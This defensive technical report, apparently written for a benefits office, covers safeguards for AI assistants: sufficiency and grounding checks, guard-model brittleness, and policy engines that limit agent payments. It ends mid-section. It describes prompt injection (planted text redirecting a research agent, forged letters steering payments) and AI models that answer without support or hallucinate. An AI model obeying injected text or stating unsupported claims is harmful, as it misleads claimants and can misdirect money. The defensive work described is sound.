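Models find it harder to recognize that an answer is missing when the retrieved passages are closely related to the question. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Each model received 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones. In the insufficient cases, a needed passage had been deleted or replaced with a related one, or the passages had been paired with a question they didn't answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the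 insufficient cases, and they refused up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so leading commercial models may do better.

Chen and colleagues then built RINSE, a check that runs before the model writes anything. It combines three scores:

- how well the passages cover each part of the question;
- whether any passage contains text that a question-answering model prefers to "no answer";
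- whether a small language model's internal state, after it has read the passages together, resembles its state for sufficient evidence.

RINSE adjusts each of its three scores for the number of passages, puts them on a common scale and adds them. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, it scored the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time. The figure was 78.4% for GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model that Chen and colleagues asked directly, and would be 50% for guessing. RINSE typically took 36.5 milliseconds per question.

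RINSE had a modest effect as a gate. With it in front of the 12 models, the average share of insufficient cases they answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, and the share of sufficient cases they answered fell from 86.1% to 78.3%. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 questions about rules, and the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer 900 of them. At those rates, the gate would cut unsupported answers from 64 to 51 and supported answers from 775 to 705, so the office would refer 70 answerable questions to stop 13 unsupported answers. That may be worthwhile for eligibility questions but probably not for questions about forms. A stricter threshold would stop more unsupported answers but also refer more answerable questions.

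Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context, partly from memory. They combined a rating of whether the context was sufficient with the model's own confidence to decide when it should abstain. Among the answers given, the share that were correct rose by up to 2–10%. Unsupported answers are less useful to a benefits office, even when correct, because a caseworker can't trace them to a rule.

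A check that identifies the missing fact is more useful than a bare refusal. *S2G-RAG* (2026) uses a model to judge whether the passages suffice and, if they don't, to list the gaps. The assistant can then search the rulebook again if the limit for couples is missing, or ask the claimant if her income is missing. After one failed attempt, it should say that it couldn't find the answer and pass the question to a caseworker, along with the passages and the list of gaps.

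### A superseded income limit

Suppose the monthly income limit for a couple rose from $2,400 to $2,600 on 1 July. The policy team added the new rule but forgot to enter an end date for the old one, and the software didn't check for overlaps. In October, a claimant whose household earns $2,500 a month asks the assistant what the limit is. The search returns the old passage, which uses almost the same words as her question, and misses the new one, which gives the figure in a table. The assistant tells her it is $2,400, so she doesn't apply.

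| Control | What happens to the old passage |
|---|---|
| Right to add documents | Passes: the policy team added it correctly last year |
| Expiry date | **Would have stopped it:** with an end date of 1 July, the search would have skipped it |
| Provenance | Passes: it is a genuine official rule |
| Access rights | Pass: anyone may read the rulebook |
| Relevance ranking | Puts it first |
| Marking as data | No effect: the passage contains no instruction |
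| Sufficiency test | Passes: the passage states a limit for couples |

The overlap check would also have helped, because the team would have had to enter the missing date. Checking the answer against its source later would not have revealed the problem if the check used the same old passage. If the search had returned both versions, a sufficiency test might have detected the contradiction.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) supports the conclusion about the sufficiency test. Setiawan told three small models to abstain if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing. When Setiawan replaced the answer in a genuine passage with a plausible wrong one and mixed that passage with four that contained no answer, the models answered an average of 41.6% of the questions, and most of those answers repeated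 the planted error.

Setiawan also tried comparing each answer with the one the model gave without any documents, and abstaining if the two conflicted. The share of misleading cases that the models answered fell to 13.3%, but the share of cases with good evidence that they answered also fell, from 79.3% to 33.4%. The method would work especially badly for the benefits office. If the model had learned the $2,400 limit in training, the system would accept an answer based on the old passage and abstain on one based on the new passage.

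### When guard models read retrieved documents

Operators sometimes send the whole prompt, including the retrieved documents, to a guard model. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change a guard's verdict. The study used Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, along with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two general-purpose models prompted to act as guards.

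The study paired each of 6,795 harmful queries with the five most relevant passages from English Wikipedia. Each guard judged the query alone and then with its passages. For the test of output guards, eight language models wrote 54,179 responses, and the guards judged each response twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its passages. The query and the response stayed the same, so a robust guard should have given the same verdict both times.

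As input filters, the guards changed their verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing 24% of its verdicts, about nine in ten of them for the worse, so it missed roughly 19 more harmful queries in every hundred. As output filters, the guards changed 8.4% of their verdicts. She et al. examined 150 of those changes by hand and judged 64% to be for the worse. gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable input guard but the least stable output guard.

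A single passage caused many of the changes, and further passages added few. Random passages also changed verdicts, though usually less often than relevant ones, and a different search method reduced the problem but didn't remove it. On 1,569 harmless queries that sound dangerous, the input guards changed about 14% of their verdicts, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. Encyclopaedic text seems to push guards towards "safe", which reduces false alarms and increases misses. An operator might try to compensate with a stricter threshold, but the study didn't test this, and the effect varied a lot between guards.

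She and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither did much. More reasoning reduced gpt-oss-120B's rate of changes by about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. They left the smaller gpt-oss model out of this test because it often used up its token allowance before reaching a verdict. A prompt telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced the changes for three of the five input guards and all five output guards. But for four of the input guards, it raised the share of changes that were for the worse.

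The study covers five guards and one collection of documents, so the benefits office should repeat the comparison with its own guard and rulebook. The results also suggest a simpler remedy of keeping the documents away from the guard. The guard can check the claimant's message before the software adds any passages, and later check the reply alongside that message, without the passages. An injection detector can examine each uploaded document separately. If the office buys a packaged guard, it should ask the vendor which text the guard receives.

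## Checking that answers are supported by their sources

A model can misreport even a current and relevant passage. It may change a 30-day deadline to three months, or add a condition that belongs to another benefit. The grounding check looks for such errors after the model writes its answer and before anyone relies on it.

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose the assistant drafts this reply: "The income limit for a couple is $2,600 a month. It rose on 1 July, so your household, which earns $2,500, is below it. Send the form within 30 days." The check has four steps.

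1. Software splits the reply into single claims: the limit for a couple is $2,600 a month; the limit rose on 1 July; the household earns $2,500 a month; that income is below the limit; the claimant has 30 days to send the form.
2. It finds the passages relevant to each claim. The limit and the deadline should be in the rulebook, and the income should be in the claimant's file.
3. A model or a set of fixed rules scores each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed.
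4. The system passes the reply, repairs it, withholds it or refers it to a caseworker.

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines the possible scores. A claim is supported if the passages contain enough evidence to entail it, meaning that it must be true if the passages are, and refuted if they contain enough to contradict it. It is ungrounded if they don't support it, even if it is true. The method also returns a short list of passages for the claim and another against it, so a caseworker can see the disputed sentence without rereading the whole rulebook.

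Whoever sets up a checker has to decide how much evidence a claim needs. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a claim as unsupported if the evidence is incomplete, indirect or vague. *RankJudge* (2026) is more lenient. It instructs the checker to accept reasonable inferences and, because absence is hard to verify, to skip most negative claims. Skipping them would be dangerous at the benefits office, where a negative claim such as "You don't need to report this income" could, if wrong, leave a family with a large debt. An office should check a published prompt for such exceptions before using it.

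### Splitting without losing the meaning

Splitting an answer into short claims makes it easier to check, but careless splitting can change the meaning. For example, splitting "People under 25 cannot apply unless they have children" could produce the claim "People under 25 cannot apply", which is false on its own. *TriQua* (2026) notes that extracting strictly atomic facts often removes essential context.

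*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires that the original text entail each extracted claim, that the claims together cover everything verifiable in the text, and that each claim make sense alone while keeping its original meaning. The procedure in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) selects the verifiable part of a sentence, rewrites it to stand alone and only then divides it. If the sentence can't stand alone, the procedure stops. In high-risk work, a stop should count as a failure, because otherwise a sentence such as "The same applies to you" would reach the claimant unchecked.

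Splitting an answer into claims seems to be more reliable than checking those claims against sources. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), a legal expert reviewed claims that the tool RefChecker had extracted from answers about the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law) and a French-language civil code. The expert accepted 98% of the GDPR claims and 98.7% of the civil-law ones. These figures don't measure how many claims the tool missed, so the office should have caseworkers mark every claim in a sample of letters and count how many the tool left out.

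### Entailment models and judge models

An entailment model is a classifier trained to estimate whether a passage entails a claim. Some are very small; Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, publishes one with 110 million parameters. Such models are suited to checking large numbers of simple claims that can each be checked against a single passage, like "The limit for a couple is $2,600."

A judge model is a general language model instructed to do the same job. It copes better with long reasoning and can explain its verdict, but it costs more to run, and its results depend on the prompt. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 12 general models with and without nine worked examples in the prompt, and the examples improved all but one. The office could write its examples from real disputes, such as whether "about a month" supports "30 days".

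### Citation checks

A citation check requires the model to cite a passage for each claim. Ordinary, deterministic software can then confirm that the passage exists, that the system retrieved it, and that it contains any quoted words or figures. This would catch invented court cases, which courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing.

A real citation can accompany a false statement, so an entailment or judge model still has to check whether the cited passage supports the claim. This is stricter than an ordinary grounding check, which a claim passes if any retrieved passage supports it. The stricter check suits decision letters, because a claimant who appeals needs to know which rule the office applied.

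### Formal rule checks

A formal rule check translates the office's rules and the model's claims into logic. Software called a solver then checks whether these statements can all be true together. If the rule is that a couple's monthly income must not exceed $2,600, the solver can prove that "A couple with $2,700 a month qualifies" is wrong.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a check of this kind. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service extracts rules and variables from a policy document, and the customer reviews and tests them. When the system is running, a language model translates each answer into the same variables. The service only reports its findings, so the customer's software has to block any answers that fail. A verdict of "valid" covers only what the variables capture. In AWS's example, a student's claim to an extension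 based on a fake doctor's note may pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This figure is the vendor's own best case, and it covers correct responses, so it doesn't show what share of wrong answers the check misses.

In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) used a solver to answer questions rather than to check answers. A language model extracted the facts from each question, and the solver applied the rules. With this method, the three larger models correctly answered 94–100% of 300 questions about airline fees, compared with at most 38% when they read the policy as ordinary text. On income tax questions, the method reached only 31%, compared with 10% or less without it. It did not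 consistently improve results on workplace conduct, where the rules depend on judgement.

All four models scored 31% on tax, including one with only eight billion parameters. This suggests that the encoded tax rules were incomplete, since models of such different sizes would probably not misread the questions equally often. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations.

Translation into logic is the weak point of this approach. According to *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), whether language models can accurately translate written policy into logic is a fundamental research question. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), which deals with medical devices, translates the same requirement several times independently and uses disagreement between the translations to identify ambiguous wording.

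Some ambiguity comes from the policy itself. In 94 of the 300 airline cases, the solver found more than one permissible result because the policy didn't specify which bag travelled free. Nair and colleagues told the program to choose the cheapest result. A benefits office would need its policy team to make such a choice openly. Like other fixed rules, formal checks work well for exact conditions, such as ages and dates, but badly for vague ones, such as "made reasonable efforts to find work".

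### Why an average score misleads

If one of ten claims in a reply states the wrong benefit amount, the reply still scores 90%, even though the nine correct claims don't help a claimant who budgets on that amount.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, show how far the two ways of counting can diverge. One system, which paired GPT-5 with a keyword search, had an average of 1.5% unsupported claims in its answers about the GDPR. Yet 20.1% of its answers contained at least one. The answers were long, with about 18 claims each. If a share e of claims is wrong and errors are independent, the share of n-claim answers with at least one error is

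1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.015 and n = 18 this gives about 24%, not far from what Das and colleagues measured.

In high-risk work, a reply should therefore fail if any important claim is contradicted or unsupported. This rule causes more false alarms, which add up across claims just as they do across the passages of a streamed reply. If errors are independent, the checker can wrongly flag only about 0.5% of supported claims if it is to stop no more than 5% of fully supported ten-claim drafts.

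The office can limit this drawback by applying the rule only to claims that could hurt someone. A harmless claim such as "Many people find this form confusing" can pass without a source. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a checker for biomedical answers, reports a separate error rate for safety-critical claims, but that rate counts only claims that contradict the evidence. The office's version should cover every amount, date, condition and deadline, and should fail any that the sources either contradict or don't support.

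### Repairing or withholding a failed answer

The easiest repair is to delete the unsupported claim. In its evaluation, *PANINI-DR* (2026), a paper about a research assistant, rebuilds each answer from only the claims that a model auditor accepted. Deletion works for a list of separate facts but is risky in a letter, where removing "unless your savings exceed the limit" would turn a conditional statement into a promise. The remaining text therefore needs another check.

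Another way to repair an answer is to rewrite the unsupported part. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes detectors that mark the exact words that lack support, and a pipeline that passes them to a stronger model for correction.

Looking for the missing evidence is often better than either. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested this on 64 cases in which a model needed evidence. The model gave unsupported answers in 21 of them, ten wrong and eleven right by luck. A controller then fetched the relevant evidence for only those 21 cases, and the number of correct answers rose from 54 to all 64. The experiment supplied evidence that would settle each case, but a real rulebook may not contain any.

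If a repair fails, the office should withhold the reply, but this can also remove correct answers. *PageRecall* (2026) tested a grounding gate on questions about scientific papers. The gate flagged 16 of 41 multiple-choice answers as unsupported, but 15 of those 16 were correct. Replacing all 16 with blanks cut accuracy from 90.2% to 53.7%.

That test scored a blank the same as a wrong answer, but at the benefits office a delayed reply usually does less harm than a wrong one. The gate's verdicts also had little to do with correctness. Of the 25 answers it marked as supported, 22 were right, a slightly lower share than among those it marked as unsupported. The sample is tiny, but the office should compare its own check with caseworkers' verdicts before using it to withhold answers.

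### What the check does to 10,000 drafts

Suppose 500 of the month's 10,000 drafts contain an unsupported claim that matters, and the checker misses 20% of these drafts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These figures are all invented.

| | Drafts | Stopped | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an unsupported claim | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Fully supported | 9,500 | 475 | 9,025 |
| Total | 10,000 | 875 | 9,125 |

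The check reduces the share of bad drafts from 5% to 1.1% (100 of the 9,125 that pass). More than half of the drafts it stops are good, and every stopped draft needs either a repair or a caseworker's time.

For at most 1 in 200 released drafts to be bad, the office would have to cut the checker's miss rate from 20% to about 9%. Or it could keep the same checker and cut the number of bad drafts from 500 to about 230, for instance by retrieving better passages or letting software insert the amounts. The second option is probably easier, and it also leaves fewer drafts to repair.

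### How well checkers perform on benchmarks

Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims passed. In this report's terms,

balanced accuracy = 1 − (miss rate + false alarm rate) / 2.

Guessing scores 50%, and the hypothetical checker above scores 87.5%. Published scores are mostly lower than the checker's. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports scores on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets with human labels. Qwen3-32B, a general model, averaged 77.6%, but its scores ranged from 60.2% on one dataset to 90.0% on another.

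*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared specialised detectors and judge models on four sets of machine-written summaries. The work comes largely from Vectara, whose own detectors were among those tested. GPT-4o had the best average score, 77.4%, when it judged whole summaries. Checking claims separately improved four of the seven specialised detectors, but GPT-4o scored only 73.0% that way, with a different prompt. Checking claims separately therefore doesn't guarantee better accuracy, but it does show a caseworker which sentence failed.

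Tamber and colleagues got better results by giving the judge nine other summaries of the same article in which people had already marked the errors. With these, OpenAI's o3-mini missed 74 of 396 bad summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones. The office can't prepare marked answers for every new letter, but it could do so for its most common questions, such as the savings limit, and update them whenever a rule changes.

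*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers with source texts of up to 94,000 characters. People labelled each sentence, and the whole answer received the strictest label. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the judge, caught 82.1% of the unfaithful answers, and 60.1% of its flags were right. The published scores imply that it also flagged about 29% of the faithful answers. On another dataset, RAGTruth, the same judge caught 85.6% of the unfaithful answers and flagged roughly 21% of the faithful ones.

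The table applies these rates to the office's 10,000 drafts.

| Checker and test | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Bad drafts released | Good drafts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical checker | 20% | 5% | 100 | 475 |
| o3-mini with marked examples (Tamber and colleagues) | 18.7% | 13.3% | 93 | about 1,260 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on TRIVIA+ (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues) | 17.9% | about 29% | 90 | about 2,750 |
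| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RAGTruth (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues) | 14.4% | about 21% | 72 | about 1,950 |

A miss rate of 20% is therefore realistic, but a false alarm rate of 5% looks optimistic. These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do better. The benchmarks also include harder texts than a typical benefits letter.

Long sources make checking harder. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 fell from 0.712 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.621 for those over 5,000. The F1 of a smaller model trained for the task fell from 0.725 to 0.504. The office should give its checker the relevant paragraph of a rule rather than the whole chapter.

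Buyers should also ask where a benchmark's errors and labels came from. Errors that researchers plant are easier to find than natural ones. The small trained model scored an F1 of 0.996 on a set with planted errors, but only 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Labels from another language model make the checker look more accurate than it is. One judge in Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues' test agreed with a model's labels 93.0% of the time, but with the human labels only 73.8%.

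Human labels have faults too. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and found 159 ambiguous and 117 mislabelled, about 16% in all. After they corrected the set, one specialised checker dropped from second place to fifth. A difference of two or three points between products is therefore not a good reason to choose one over the other.

### Measured errors in law and medicine

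*Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested commercial legal research tools and found hallucinations in a third of the responses from Westlaw's AI tool. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for its competitor Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for errors.

The 2026 study by Das and colleagues tested research systems instead of commercial products, using eight combinations of search method and language model on 317 questions about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%. Most of these answers contained only one such claim, so an average across all claims would hide how many answers were affected.

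They repeated the test with six of the systems on 142 questions written by a legal expert. GPT-5 with keyword search had done best on the civil code in the first test, at 8.3%, but its rate rose to 33.8% on the new questions. GPT-4 with a search by meaning did best on the new questions, at 4.2% for the GDPR and 8.5% for the civil code. The best system changed between the two tests, although the paper describes the rankings as consistent and the GPT systems did generally beat the smallest model. The office should test candidate systems on questions that its own caseworkers have written.

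Questions with a false premise were especially difficult. One example asks how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry, which the law does not require. On the expert's GDPR questions, GPT-5 with keyword search made an unsupported claim in 30.8% of its answers to false-premise questions, about twice its rate on general research questions. A claimant might similarly ask how long the waiting period is for self-employed people when there is none. The check should treat any assumption the reply accepts as a claim that needs support from the sources.

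The legal error rates are uncertain because they rely on automatic labels. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, which supplied the data, compared RefChecker's labels with those of one legal expert. Among the GDPR claims, RefChecker found only one of the seven contradictions the expert identified. Das and colleagues also give rates that count only contradicted claims. Some of these exceed the overall rates, which should be impossible if contradictions are a subset of unsupported claims, so they are best ignored.

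In medicine, retrieval has produced large improvements in some tests. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* used questions from a German guideline on oral and maxillofacial surgery. The hallucination rate fell from 42% without retrieval to 4% with it, and a pilot with 20 questions from a second guideline gave a similar result. An automated judge scored the answers, so the exact figures warrant the same caution as the legal ones.

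*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* studied a chatbot for patients about to consent to treatment. Physicians who scored its answers found hallucinations in 5 of 52 with retrieval and in 15 of 39 without. In four of the five cases with retrieval, the documents contained no answer to the patient's question. A grounding check could have withheld those four answers.

Retrieval doesn't always improve accuracy. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a comparison of three commercial models on the use of antibiotics to prevent a heart infection. Adding retrieval made two models less accurate and made almost no difference to the third.

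### Errors that a grounding check can miss

An answer can be faithful to a source that is wrong, as with the superseded income limit, so support and correctness need to be measured separately. In the legal benchmark, the retrieved text supported 90.9% of the claims that GPT-5 with keyword search made about the GDPR, but only 49.6% matched the reference answers. Some of the claims that didn't match may have been true details that the reference answers left out, so the gap may overstate the errors.

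The check misses omissions because it examines only what the reply contains. *TriQua* points out that a score based on the share of supported claims can rise when an answer makes fewer claims. In the 2024 study of legal tools, between 18% and 62% of responses were incomplete, depending on the product. To catch omissions, the office lists the facts that a reply must contain, such as the right to appeal a refusal, and the checker tests whether the reply contains each one.

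Some claims depend on several passages. Checking "Your household is below the limit", for example, requires two payslips and a rule. An entailment model that reads one passage at a time may wrongly mark the claim as unsupported, or accept it after seeing only one partner's income. Seo and colleagues found that a small specialised checker did worse than the best large model on examples that required several steps of reasoning, though training it on artificial multi-step examples helped. The office could instead check each payslip figure separately and use software to add them up.

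Arithmetic errors can also slip through. Suppose a household's only wage is $605 a week. Multiplying by 52 and dividing by 12 gives about $2,622 a month, which is above the $2,600 limit. A model that multiplies by four gets $2,420 and drafts an award. A judge model might accept that figure because it looks consistent with the payslip, but a program that recalculates the income will reject it. The program also needs a rounding rule. Seo and colleagues traced about a tenth of their ambiguous examples to numerical precision, such as whether "1000.3" supports "1000".

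A checker may also share the errors of the model it checks. In *PageRecall*, the same model wrote the answers and audited them, which may partly explain why its verdicts were so uninformative. If a model mistakes income before tax for income after tax when it drafts a letter, it may well make the same mistake when it checks the letter. A checker from a different developer makes this less likely, but the office still has to measure how often the two fail on the same drafts.

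## Limiting what an agent can do

A grounding check examines what the assistant writes, but the assistant can send a payment to the wrong account even when everything it writes is true. The office therefore needs limits on actions that still apply when the model is wrong or a prompt injection has succeeded. The outer limits determine what the agent can reach, and the inner ones determine whether a particular tool call may run.

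### From isolation to reversible operations

Isolation means running the agent in an environment that contains only what its task needs. Open Security Architecture, a community library of security patterns, lists the usual parts, including a short-lived container (a sealed-off space for running software), a read-only file system, expiring access tokens and a list of permitted network addresses. The benefits assistant needs to reach only the rulebook, the case-management system and the policy engine. If an injected instruction makes it try to send a claimant's file anywhere else, the network blocks the connection.

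Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs wider network access breaks the isolation. This upkeep is a burden for programmers, whose agents often need new tools. The benefits assistant does the same few jobs all year, so its list of addresses would rarely change. However, isolation would not block a wrong payment, because wrong payments take the same route as correct ones.

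The agent also needs its own identity. If it logs in as a caseworker, it gets all her permissions, and no one can tell from the log which of them changed a bank account. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif lists three things that current protocols can't establish about an agent's action: which agent performed it, whether that agent had the authority to do so, and whether others can verify the evidence. A separate identity helps mainly with the first. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

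Least privilege means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) works this out for a bank's agent that helps a member of staff serve a customer. The agent's authority is the intersection of what the customer authorised, what the staff member may do and what the task requires. For the benefits office, this would be

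agent's authority = claimant's consent ∩ caseworker's powers ∩ needs of the task.

Suppose a claimant has agreed that the office may read her payslips and pay her landlord. Her caseworker handles 200 cases and can approve payments of up to $1,000. The agent's task is to pay one month's rent, so it may read this claimant's payslips and request one payment. It can't open the other 199 files, even though the caseworker can, because this task doesn't rely on those claimants' consent.

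A list of allowed tools implements these permissions. Awesome Copilot's *Agent Safety & Governance*, a guide for developers, recommends authorising tools separately from registering them, so that the software can include a tool that the agent isn't allowed to use. If a supplier's update adds a tool for closing claims, for example, the assistant can't call it until someone at the office adds it to the list. A list of forbidden tools would allow the new tool by default.

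Tools should also accept only narrow requests. A tool that returns the current rule on a named topic exposes far less than one that runs any database query, which exposes the whole database. Each argument needs a strict format, such as an amount in whole cents, an existing case number, or a reason from a fixed list. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) calls such a typed request the "narrow waist" between a model's probabilistic reasoning and the deterministic software that holds authority. Leaving fields out is safer still. If software can look up the amount and account in the approved decision, the model only needs to supply the decision's number.

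Spending and rate limits cap the loss if other controls fail. Suppose the assistant requests about 200 payments in an eight-hour day, and payments above $500 go to a separate review. A limit of 30 payments an hour leaves a little room for busy periods. If a fault misdirects every payment and staff take four hours to notice, the office could lose up to

$500 × 30 × 4 = $60,000.

The office can't do much to reduce this by tightening the hourly limit, because a lower limit would soon delay honest payments. A separate limit on the riskiest payments works better. If the office allows only five payments a day to accounts added in the past week, a thief who gets a new account into the system can receive at most $2,500 a day. Open Security Architecture lists limits for each session, but the office needs to count payments across all sessions. With 100 conversations open at once, a limit of three payments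 per session would still permit 300 payments.

Mistakes do less harm when operations can be reversed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which studies approval for coding agents, tests approvers in a transactional set-up, where the system rolls back any command the approver blocks and gives the agent the reason. The paper also describes YoloFS, a system that doesn't block commands. Instead, it summarises the changes after each command, lets the agent inspect and revert them, and stages the result before handing it to the user. The benefits office could similarly have the assistant edit a draft copy of a case file, which a caseworker then merges or discards.

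An executed payment can't be rolled back in this way. The office can hold routine payments until six in the evening, so a caseworker who notices a mistake in the afternoon can still cancel the payment. It should exempt urgent payments, because a few hours may matter to someone facing eviction.

### One payment through the policy engine

The policy engine applies many of these limits when the agent tries to act. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a mandatory, deterministic boundary between an agent's reasoning and its real-world actions. The software first converts each request to a standard form, so that "$310" and "310.00" cannot get different decisions. The payment service should accept requests only from the engine, and the assistant should have no credentials for that service, so that it cannot bypass the boundary.

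Suppose that on Monday a caseworker approves $310 towards a claimant's rent, payable to her landlord on Thursday. When the assistant requests the payment on Thursday, the engine checks the request against records that the model cannot edit.

| Check | What the engine compares | Example of a request it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's identity and the caseworker it acts for, with the current registers | The caseworker left the team on Tuesday |
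| Tool | The requested tool, with the list for this task | The assistant tries to change an account |
| Recipient | The account in the request, with the account in the approved decision | The account comes from a letter that arrived on Wednesday |
| Amount | The amount in the request, with the approved amount and the remaining spending limits | The request is for $3,100 |
| Case status | The live case record, with the statuses that permit payment | The case is suspended |
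| Approval | The approval's expiry date and whether an earlier request has used it | The office has already paid this month's rent |

*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* ties each approval to the exact request, the agent, the policy, an expiry date and a nonce (a value the system accepts only once). The caseworker's approval of $310 to the landlord therefore can't authorise $310 to anybody else. The engine should check the approval and mark it as used in a single database operation. Otherwise, if two identical requests arrive together, the engine might accept both before it marks the approval as used.

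If every check succeeds, the engine passes the request to the payment service. If any check fails, the engine rejects the request and gives the caseworker the reason. If the case-management system is offline, the engine holds the payment because it cannot read the case status. The six checks establish only that the payment matches the approved decision, so they would not catch a decision based on a misread payslip.

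### Why a permission at start-up is unsafe

Suppose the claimant phones on Wednesday to say she has moved out, and the caseworker suspends the case. An engine that reads the case record on Thursday stops the payment. If the assistant had received permission for the whole task on Monday, that permission would still be valid on Thursday, and the office would pay a landlord she no longer rents from.

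Some defences decide only once what an agent may do. According to *Ajar* (2026), which measures the privileges that agent defences leave open, a system called AC4A sets permissions once per task, before the agent proposes any call, and bases every later decision on them. This may be adequate for a task that takes a minute and depends on nothing that changes, but it is unsuitable for one that lasts several days.

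According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a person who loses authority partway through a task stops, but an agent with no way to escalate the matter carries on. The document also covers whether the person who delegated the authority can still authorise, redirect or revoke the action when it happens. If a claimant died between approval and payment, for example, the assistant's credentials would still be valid, so the engine also has to check the claimant's record.

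*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) argues that periodic reviews are not enough for agents in finance. It recommends reauthorising an agent whenever the underlying model updates, the workflow changes, or an external interface alters the controls on execution. The benefits office could enforce this with a fixed rule that makes the engine refuse payment requests from any combination of model and workflow that staff haven't tested.

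### Singapore's checkpoints for financial agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026, together with financial institutions and technology companies. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the non-binding framework puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes a system for checking an agent's intended actions. The "governance envelope" is a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. The system first verifies that the action comes from a registered agent. It then retrieves the relevant controls from a repository, which may contain regulations, the institution's own policies, product rules and customers' mandates.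 A disposition engine compares the action with those controls and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. An append-only, tamper-evident log records each decision.

Fintech News Singapore explains that "observe" allows an action to proceed but flags it for monitoring. This would suit an unusual search of the rulebook but not a doubtful payment, because the money might be gone before anyone read the flag. For payments, the benefits office might deny one on a closed case, escalate a first payment to a new account, and automatically execute a repeat payment that a caseworker has already approved.

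An agent's stated reason for an action helps a caseworker or auditor understand the request, but it shouldn't count as proof. A model misled by a forged letter may produce a convincing reason for paying the wrong person. The engine should check the recipient against the approved decision, whatever the stated reason.

MAS reports that companies have already applied SAFR to payments, including routine transactions that agents execute within predefined mandates (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026). These uses suggest that the design is practical, but they provide little evidence of how many wrong payments such checkpoints stop.

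Outsiders may also struggle to judge a checkpoint whose rules they can't see. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes pairing runtime controls with a written profile that states what a deployment may do and how well the evidence supports those limits. If the benefits office published a statement that its assistant can never change a bank account, an auditor could test whether the engine enforces that limit. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* also proposes that institutions keep the exact content of tool calls and the policy thresholds in force at the time. An auditor who had these and the relevant case records could rerun an old request and check whether the engine reaches the same verdict.

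### What an added instruction achieves

Writing an instruction in the prompt takes far less work than building a policy engine. Ghosh and colleagues measured the effect of such an instruction on NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, an agent that searches documents and the web and writes reports. They planted text in its sources to make it add unrelated links or phrases to a report. They then changed the prompt for the final step to tell the model to leave out links and text unrelated to the original topic.

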